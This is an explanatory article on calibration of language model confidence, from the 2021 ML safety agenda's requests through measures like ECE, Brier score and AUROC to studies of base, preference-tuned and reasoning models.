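# Calibration of language model outputs from 2021 to reasoning models

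## What is calibration, and what did the 2021 safety list ask for?

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of answers matches the share of those answers that are right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. A language model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not a single one, so one dry day after a 70% forecast doesn't show whether the weather service is well calibrated. The subject is much older than language models. One of the standard scores for probability forecasts comes from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier in *Monthly Weather Review*.

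Calibration matters to anyone deciding whether to act on an AI system's answer. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) included it in their research agenda for safe machine learning (ML), *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, arguing that human monitors must know when to trust a deployed system and when to override it. Knowing this lets monitors prevent many failures and makes them less likely to defer too readily and cede control to the system. The system's confidence could signal when an input falls outside what the paper calls its "domain of competence", the set of inputs it can handle. In 2021 this signal was poor because models were often overconfident, meaning that their confidence was higher than their accuracy.

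The agenda's four areas are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It places calibration under monitoring and groups it with honesty as a problem of "representative" outputs. An appendix rates each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Calibration and honesty together received the top mark for importance, reserved for problems whose solution would reduce risks from "more plausible permanent catastrophes". They received the middle mark for neglectedness because they already got some attention at leading conferences, and for tractability because Hendrycks and colleagues expected steady progress. Since the marks also cover honesty, they are only a rough guide to how the four authors saw calibration alone.

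### The five requests

One paragraph of the paper sets out what researchers could do about calibration. It holds five requests:

1. Better calibration on typical test data, which resembles the data the model trained on.
2. Calibration on data unlike the training data, which the paper called "the greater challenge".
3. Uncertainty that a system communicates in language.
4. Probabilities with contingencies, such as a 60% chance of event A if event B occurs and a 25% chance if it does not.
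5. Calibrated confidence for free-form answers of a sentence or a paragraph, where earlier work had dealt with single labels.

The second request is harder than the first because good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. This matters for monitoring because a supervisor most needs the confidence figure when a system encounters something new.

The paper gives the contingent forecast as an example of how uncertainty might be expressed in language. Such a forecast contains more information than a single number. Someone who gives B a 40% chance can work out the overall chance of A as 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25%, or 39%. If B then happens, the forecast supplies the new figure, 60%, whereas a supervisor given only the 39% would have to ask again. The contingent forecast is also harder to test, because the 60% counts only in cases where B occurred and the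 25% only in cases where it didn't.

Calibration is harder to test on free-form answers than on labels. Any test needs a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Both are easy to get for a label such as "cat". But a paragraph can be partly right, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, still describe defining these two inputs for open-ended text as an unsolved problem.

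Hendrycks and colleagues set no numerical target for any of the five.

### From a language model to a confidence figure

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Training shapes those probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, which produces a pretrained or base model. Preference tuning then moves the base model toward answers that people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference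 optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. A more recent stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a checker to reward correct final answers, for instance to maths problems. Reasoning models, which typically go through this stage, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Pretraining scores the model's probabilities against real text, which helps explain why large pretrained models are well calibrated on many tasks. Preference tuning rewards answers that people like, and RLVR in its plain form rewards correct answers, both regardless of how confident the model said it was.

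Researchers read confidence from a language model in three main ways. The first, token-probability confidence, uses the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens it writes. On a multiple-choice question this can be as simple as the probability of the letter "B". For a longer answer of *T* tokens, the probabilities of the tokens multiply, each one depending on the question and on the tokens already written:

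$$P(\text{answer})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.65, the product of the three. This product shrinks as answers get longer, whether or not they are correct, so researchers often correct for length by taking the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. That gives 0.87 for the same answer, so the measured confidence depends on whether researchers apply the correction.

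Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, either as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". It is available even when a provider hides the token probabilities, and it is the only one of the three that ordinary users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it mixes two questions: whether the model has any usable information about its own uncertainty, and whether its words convey that information accurately.

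Sampling-based confidence measures how often a model gives the same answer. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and records 70% confidence if seven agree. This takes ten times the computation, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, since ten identical wrong answers score 100%.

The three readings can disagree for the same model, so saying that a model "is calibrated" means little without specifying the reading. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore scores the readings separately and treats numbers and words as two kinds of stated confidence.

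### The measures, with a worked example

An imaginary model gave 100 answers. It gave 60 of them with 95% confidence, and 54 of those were right. It gave the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 16 of those were right. The model is overconfident in both groups, since only 90% of the first group and 40% of the second were right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. It sorts the *N* answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *b*, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers, *n_b*, in each:

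$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

In the example the gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, where 0 is the best possible score. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model fall below it. The choice of bins affects ECE. If a group that is ten points overconfident shares a bin with an equally large group that is ten points underconfident, the two gaps cancel and the bin adds nothing to ECE.

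The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *c* and its outcome *z*, where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

The 54 right answers at 95% each add 0.0025 to the sum, and the 6 wrong ones each add 0.9025. The 16 right answers at 60% each add 0.16, and the 24 wrong ones each add 0.36. The total is 16.75, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.1675. Lower is better. Most of the penalty comes from wrong answers, and one wrong answer at 95% adds as much as 361 right ones.

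The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the forecaster reports *q*. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Without the squares the rule would break. The expected absolute difference is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, and for any *p* above one half it is smallest at *q* = 1, so a forecaster who was 60% sure would do best to claim certainty. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats, and its failure takes another form, which the constant forecaster below makes plain.

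AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

Here *c*⁺ is the confidence of a right answer and *c*⁻ that of a wrong one. The example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and another 708 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Other names for the same idea include "discriminability" and, in *CALIBER* (2026), "failure prediction".

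All of these measures need only a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether it is correct, and most current benchmarks can supply both. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

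### Two ways a calibration figure misleads

The next table sets the worked example beside four other models, each with 100 answers.

| Confidence given | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 54 and 16 | 0.11 | 0.1675 | 0.79 |
| 90% on the same 60, 40% on the same 40 | 54 and 16 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 70% on all | 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on all | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
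| 90% on all | 85 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

The model that gives 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it is useless to a monitor. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields zero ECE, while right and wrong answers get identical scores. A supervisor with time to check 40 of the 100 answers would catch 24 of the 30 mistakes by checking the first model's 40 low-confidence answers. With the constant model, the supervisor could only pick at random and would catch 12 on average. Yet the constant model has the better ECE, 0 compared with 0.11. The Brier score correctly ranks the first model as better, and AUROC shows why.

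*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the converse in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, which combined strong discrimination with high ECE. High ECE is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Anyone with a set of marked answers can relabel 95% as 90% and 60% as 40%, as in the table's second row, which reduces ECE to zero and leaves AUROC unchanged. Relabelling can't improve the constant model's discrimination, because that model gives every answer the same confidence.

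A monitor needs calibration as well as discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because AUROC ignores whether confidence matches accuracy, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a check carries a loss of 1 unit and a missed mistake a loss of 12. At 95% confidence, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, so the supervisor skips it. But the true error rate in that group is 10%, so the real expected loss is 1.2, and the supervisor should have checked even though the ranking was good. *CALIBER* reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together for this sort of reason.

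Comparing models by calibration scores can also mislead. In the last two rows of the table, confidence stays at 90% on every answer while accuracy rises from 60% to 85%. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05, although confidence still gives no information about which answers are wrong. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a model with constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a*, ECE is |*a* − *q*| and the Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). As long as the model is overconfident and *q* is above one half, both scores improve as accuracy rises. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report better calibration for a more capable model with the same confidence behaviour.

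Yang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real models. They compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, and models with their reasoning mode on and off, across five datasets. Their three measures of confidence were the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its samples, and the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67. Next they controlled for accuracy in three ways. The first compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. The second gives extra weight to the stronger model's mistakes until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. The third has both models judge a shared pool of answers. The model with the better raw ECE kept its lead under all three controls in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons.

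For the 85% model in the table, the reweighting counts each right answer as 0.71 and each wrong one as 2.67. As intended, this lowers its weighted accuracy to 60% and raises its ECE back to 0.30, the same as the weaker model's. But the same reweighting would give an ECE of 0.25 to a perfectly calibrated model that is right 85% of the time and always gives 85% confidence. A reversal under this control therefore shows that the raw ranking depends on accuracy. It doesn't prove that the ranking was false, and 28.3% is probably an overestimate of how often raw comparisons mislead.

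Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks simply track general capability, and found that for calibration the answer depends on the metric. Across chat models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They concluded that the Brier score is suitable for comparing methods on a single model but highly misleading for comparing different models.

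They explain that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration gap and a term called refinement. Refinement is the average of *a*(1 − *a*) over the confidence groups, where *a* is a group's accuracy, and it shrinks as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. In the worked example, the squared gap is 0.0175 and refinement is 0.15, so about nine tenths of the score does not measure calibration in the strict sense.

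The 20.1% seems hard to reconcile with the −0.67 that Yang and colleagues reported. The difference may come from how confidence was measured. Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to the answer options, which can rise and fall with difficulty. Higher accuracy automatically improves ECE only when confidence stays the same, and the confidence that Yang and colleagues elicited may have varied less. Whatever the cause, an ECE comparison between two models is safest when it includes their accuracy and AUROC.

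### What researchers knew by 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues cited *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) for the claim that models are overconfident. The study compared image classifiers of different generations. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85% (0.0485 on the scale used above). A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%.

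Guo and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a low probability on the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident about them, but that extra confidence is unwarranted on new images. In one training run, the test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, while the likelihood on test images got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation were all associated with higher ECE, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

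They also had a remedy, temperature scaling. It divides all of a model's logits *z* by one number *T* before the softmax, so that confidence becomes

$$\hat q=\max_k\ \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

After training, *T* is set to the value that gives the highest likelihood to the labels in a separate set of examples. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With four options and logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the top option has a probability of 81% at *T* = 1 and 55% at *T* = 2. Changing *T* doesn't change which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, fitting *T* cut the large network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and on the image datasets it beat most of the more elaborate methods.

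On that evidence, the first of the five requests already had an easy solution for classifiers four years before the list appeared. The second did not, because the method assumes that the examples used for fitting resemble those the model is later used on. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues of what happens when that assumption fails. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes that study's finding that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate as the data shift away from the training data.

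Work on language showed the same split. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models of 110 million parameters each, to classify text. On test data like the training data, ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7% across three tasks, and temperature scaling reduced it to about 1%. They then took models trained to choose the most likely continuation of a sentence and tested them on HellaSwag, a version of the task designed to be hard for such models. BERT's accuracy fell from 79% to 34% and its ECE rose from 2.5% to 12.6%. Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar data left BERT's ECE at 12.8%. Label smoothing, a change to training that stops the model from placing all its probability on one label, reduced RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSwag from 11.9% to 2.1% but worsened calibration on the familiar data.

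BERT and RoBERTa were used there as classifiers. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) studied models that generate their answers, which is closer to how people use language models today. They gave T5, BART and GPT-2 questions with a set of candidate answers, and took each candidate's probability divided by the total for all candidates as the model's confidence in it. Their answer to whether these probabilities were well calibrated was "a relatively emphatic no". UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets, had an ECE of 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice tests, where it was 77% accurate, and 0.222 on a harder exam, where it was 44% accurate. These ECE figures cover every candidate answer, not just the one chosen, so they are not directly comparable with those for the image classifiers. Most confidences were close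 to 0 or 1. For example, on a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 put essentially all its probability on respiration, although the correct answer is photosynthesis.

The miscalibration came partly from the model's sensitivity to wording. For one question, it gave the correct answer "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and the near-synonym "dedicated" 0.94. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases improved calibration, as did temperature scaling, fine-tuning on the candidate sets, and adding a relevant Wikipedia passage to the question. Together, these four methods cut UnifiedQA's ECE on the first group of tests from 0.095 to 0.044. The temperature fitted on one collection of datasets was 1.35, but the best value for the test datasets was 1.13, and this mismatch left the model underconfident in places.

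Jiang and colleagues left out free-form answers because they had no good way to mark a paraphrase of a correct answer as correct. The fifth request on the 2021 list therefore had almost no earlier work to build on. They also found that, contrary to the results on images, the larger model was better calibrated. The 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA was more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter version and had a lower ECE (0.067 against 0.095). They suggested that the difference came from the very large text corpora, because a network that has completely fitted a small set of photographs can only learn to be more confident, while a language model trained on web text is still far from fitting all its data.

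## Why are pretrained language models well calibrated?

Two years after Jiang and colleagues emphatically concluded that language models were not well calibrated, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic came close to the opposite conclusion in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They found that large pretrained models gave probabilities that matched their accuracy on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, without temperature scaling or any other correction.

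The study used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and from MMLU and several other sets, including TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.

Calibration depended heavily on the format of the questions. Each question listed its options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the model answered with a letter alone, so its confidence in an option was the probability of a single token. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model must write out the whole answer. The probability is then split between different wordings of the same answer, as it was between "devoted" and "dedicated" for Jiang and colleagues.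 Single-letter answers avoid this problem.

Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved again when the prompt included a few solved examples. But across the BIG-Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was difficult for language models of the time. Their low accuracy came with low confidence, which is useful to a monitor.

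When the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt did not help. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each option is correct on its own. This is closer to a supervisor's task, because a supervisor usually has one answer and no list of alternatives.

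### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues therefore tried asking about one answer at a time. They first took the correct option and a random wrong option from existing tests and asked the model whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions too, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. They then applied the method to answers that the model had written itself, which takes three steps:

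1. The researcher asks an open question and samples an answer from the model.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the sample as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The researcher reads off the probability that the model gives to (A).

This probability, called P(True), is a form of token-probability confidence taken from the model's verdict on the answer rather than from the answer's own tokens. The verdict is a choice between two letters whether the answer is one word or a fifty-line program, so the answer's length and wording no longer directly distort the probability.

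The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school maths problems and Python functions. Models were worse at judging their own samples than at judging options written by people. A model's samples are by construction answers that it rates as plausible, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the samples came from smaller models.

Without examples from the dataset, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, for instance, the largest model gave nearly every sample a probability above 50%, including the wrong ones. Putting twenty examples in the prompt mostly fixed this. Calibration improved more than AUROC, so the examples mainly taught the model which probabilities to assign to answers it could already tell apart.

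Performance improved further when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one of them. For example, a prompt about the third US president might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, followed by the question of whether "James Monroe" is correct. The list gives the model information about which other answers are plausible by its own estimate and which of them recur. This helped significantly on tasks with short answers but less on code and maths, where answers are long. On every task, combining the five samples with the 20 examples gave the best Brier score of the three methods compared.

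Samples with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than samples overall, and the difference grew with model size. So by 2022 a base model could give a usable confidence estimate for an open-ended answer, at least after seeing examples of the task. Kadavath and colleagues did not explain where this ability came from.

### Calibration of meanings

Pretrained language models are well calibrated partly because of their training loss. Each token of real text adds −ln *p* to the loss, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so it favours calibrated probabilities for tokens. On a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, the whole answer is one token, so calibrated token probabilities are enough to make the answers calibrated.

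The pretraining loss does not obviously explain calibration on open questions, where a model can word the same answer in different ways. The loss treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as three unrelated strings. Yet in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models are also well calibrated about meanings, and they proposed a mechanism to explain it.

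Their definition starts from a function *B* that sorts every possible answer *z* to a question *x* into one of a number of groups. If *B* sorts by meaning, the three answers above all go into the Paris group. The probability of a group *k* is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

Nobody can add up all those strings, so in practice the researcher estimates the sum by sampling. If 35 of 50 samples mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. Write *k*\* for the group with the highest probability and *y* for the reference answer. The model is *B*-calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

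$$\Pr\bigl(B(x,y)=k^{*}\,\bigm|\,\pi_x(k^{*})=c\bigr)=c$$

This is the usual definition of calibration applied to sampling-based confidence. The researcher grades the most common answer, which may differ from the answer in a single sample.

*B* could group answers by their meaning, first letter or language, and a model could be calibrated under one grouping and badly miscalibrated under another. Lettered multiple choice is the special case in which each group contains one token.

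### Miscalibration as a missed chance to lower the loss

Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. A simple way to improve it is to multiply the probability of every string in the top group by 0.643 whenever the model's confidence is 70%, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The top group falls from 70% to 60%, and the other groups combined rise from 30% to 40%.

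The effect on the loss is easy to work out. On the 60% of questions where the top group is right, the probability of the reference answer falls by a factor of 0.6/0.7, which adds 0.154 to the loss. On the other 40%, it rises by a factor of 0.4/0.3, which takes off 0.288. The average change is

$$0.6\times 0.154-0.4\times 0.288\approx-0.023$$

The loss falls even though the model has learned no new facts about the world. For a general confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, the best possible saving of this kind is

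$$a\ln\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

which is zero when *c* equals *a* and positive otherwise.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the connection holds in both directions and for any grouping. A model is perfectly *B*-calibrated exactly when adjusting the top group's probability according to the model's confidence cannot lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

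This theorem holds for any model, trained or not. The conclusion that real base models are calibrated also depends on the conjecture that pretraining finds these reductions in loss.

### The conjectured steps

The first conjecture is that pretraining will already have made any simple change that would lower the model's loss and that the model could easily have learned. Błasiok and colleagues proposed this assumption in 2023 and later proved a related but weaker result about networks that minimise their loss over a slightly larger family of networks. The assumption is fairly modest because it rules out only easy improvements, so the model need not be the best possible predictor of text.

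This explanation also accounts for the difference in calibration between language models and the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. People who train classifiers often keep training to reduce classification error even as the loss on new images rises, as happened in one run in that study, whereas people who train language models stop before the loss on new text rises. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, this is why some classifiers are badly overconfident while all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly.

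The other conjecture concerns which changes are easy to learn. The rule in the example acts on whole answers, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to know which first tokens lead to them. Let *g* be the chance that the finished answer will fall in the top group, given the tokens so far and the candidate for the next one. The rule then multiplies the probability of that candidate by

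$$1-g+0.643\,g$$

before rescaling. If the first word is "Paris", *g* is close to 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it is "Rome", *g* is close to 0 and the factor is 1. If it is "The", the answer is still open. With *g* at 0.7 the factor is 0.75, which the rescaling turns back into 1, so the probability of "The" stays the same and the adjustment happens later in the sentence.

The model can therefore apply the rule only if it has access to *g* at every step, including the first. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if it does, adding a small circuit to the existing network is enough to carry out the adjustment. Their proof shows that a network can represent this circuit, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show training would find it.

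The experiments test a simplified version of the condition. A base model should be calibrated about meanings if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread over the groups. It doesn't need to be able to answer correctly. A model can plausibly make this prediction for "What is the capital of France?", but for a maths problem that takes ten lines of working, it usually can't predict its final number until it has done the working.

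The mechanism gives no reason to expect calibration when a model writes a chain of thought before it answers, or when later training replaces the pretraining loss with a different objective, as preference tuning and RLVR do. The model may still be well calibrated in either case, but something else would have to explain it.

### Tests on real models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, after a chain of thought. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, with help from another language model for the factual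 questions and for maths answers in full sentences.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated, whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The results were similar for both styles, which supports the idea that calibration depends on an answer's meaning and not its exact words. This also partly meets the fifth request on the 2021 list, for calibrated confidence in free-form answers, though each sentence contained only one fact that could be marked right or wrong.

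Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as those with 70 billion, although they answered far fewer questions correctly. A weak model can be well calibrated because it can spread its samples over many wrong answers and so have low confidence. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues point out that such results concern the probabilities of answer letters. The results may differ because the lettered format also requires the model to connect each letter with its option, which small models may do badly.

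Preference tuning harmed calibration in the tests, and a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggested that the change in training objective was the cause.

Even base models lost calibration when they used chain of thought. On the same maths problems, they were calibrated when they had to answer immediately but underconfident when they could reason first. On GSM8K, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the same number and the rest contain scattered mistakes, confidence is 60%, while the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time. In the abstract of their 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues give the intuition that models cannot predict their final answers before they finish generating them. The theory explains the loss of calibration here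 but does not predict that the models will be underconfident.

To test the condition itself, the researchers also added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to give the model's final answer immediately, with the same distribution over groups as the model's own 50 samples. In the chain-of-thought case, the adapter had to skip the reasoning. They then measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers on 2,000 GSM8K problems held out from training.

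The original model was well calibrated when the adapter predicted the spread well, and poorly calibrated when it didn't. The poor cases were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in full sentences. The latter is the most informative because both failures occurred without chain of thought. Still, the evidence consists of 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset, and chain of thought changes much else besides the model's ability to predict its own answer.

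The adapter test uses only questions and the model's samples. If the relationship holds more widely, researchers could estimate, without knowing the correct answers, whether a base model is likely to be calibrated on a type of question.

### Evidence from 2026

Later measurements support the basic finding for multiple choice but show that it is narrow. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six newer base models on MMLU. It compared the probabilities of the four answer letters with P(True) and with two kinds of stated confidence, scoring the confidence in every option, right or wrong. The table gives the ECE for each.

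| Base model | Letter probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

All six models have reasonably well calibrated letter probabilities but poorly calibrated stated percentages. Pretraining evidently gives a model calibrated probabilities without teaching it to report them. Calibration also doesn't improve steadily with size in the table, since the larger Gemma model's letter probabilities have a higher ECE than the smaller one's.

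Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE in the table, 0.02 on P(True), but this figure is misleading. Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave every option a 25% probability would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma's Brier score is 0.1882, so it is close to the constant forecaster described in the previous section. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar ECE but a Brier score of 0.0992, so its P(True) does carry information about which options are right.

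Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that base models in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families were better calibrated than their post-trained versions on free-form answers to TriviaQA questions. They used the average probability of the answer's tokens as confidence, so the result independently supports the contrast between base and post-trained models but doesn't test the grouping theory.

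They also had each base model score answers that its post-trained version had written. On TriviaQA the ECE was 0.03 for Llama and Olmo and 0.11 for Qwen. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, two other question-answering sets, it was between 0.21 and 0.32 for all three. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that when Qwen3 base models scored the long outputs of their post-trained versions, the resulting confidence was worse than simple agreement among samples. A base model's good calibration on its own short answers is therefore weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on another model's text.

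A later study appears to contradict the chain-of-thought result. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured agreement among ten sampled answers to science and maths questions that require long reasoning, and found that it tracked accuracy well. They say this extends the work of Nakkiran and colleagues, which they describe as covering only short, single-step answers. But the earlier study also tested chain of thought on GSM8K, one of the datasets Müller and colleagues used, and found poor calibration there.

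The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this experiment because those models did not understand the long-form tasks well enough, so the results do not challenge Nakkiran and colleagues' finding about base models. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately instead of choosing among them. Their summary statistic is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which stays high even if a model is underconfident at every level. But they also report that the calibration curves lie close to the diagonal, so the two studies do conflict on instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

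### Limits for a monitor

A base model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular subjects. Suppose that it gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers about geography, of which 90 are right, and 100 answers about tax law, of which 50 are right. It is perfectly calibrated over all 200 answers, but a supervisor who handles only tax questions would trust it far too much. By the loss argument, if the model can easily tell the two subjects apart, pretraining should already have lowered its confidence on tax law, because doing so reduces the loss. The remaining calibration errors are likely to be in groups of questions that the model can't readily recognise, and a supervisor may not recognise them either.

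The theory also covers only the top answer. If a model's samples are 70% Paris, 20% Rome and 10% Berlin, the theory gives a reason to trust the 70% but no comparable reason to trust the other two figures. Calibrating every group at once would take far more adjustments than a model could plausibly learn, and even measuring that calibration is impractical when there are many groups. The contingent forecasts on the 2021 list need sound probabilities for several outcomes, so this mechanism is not enough for them.

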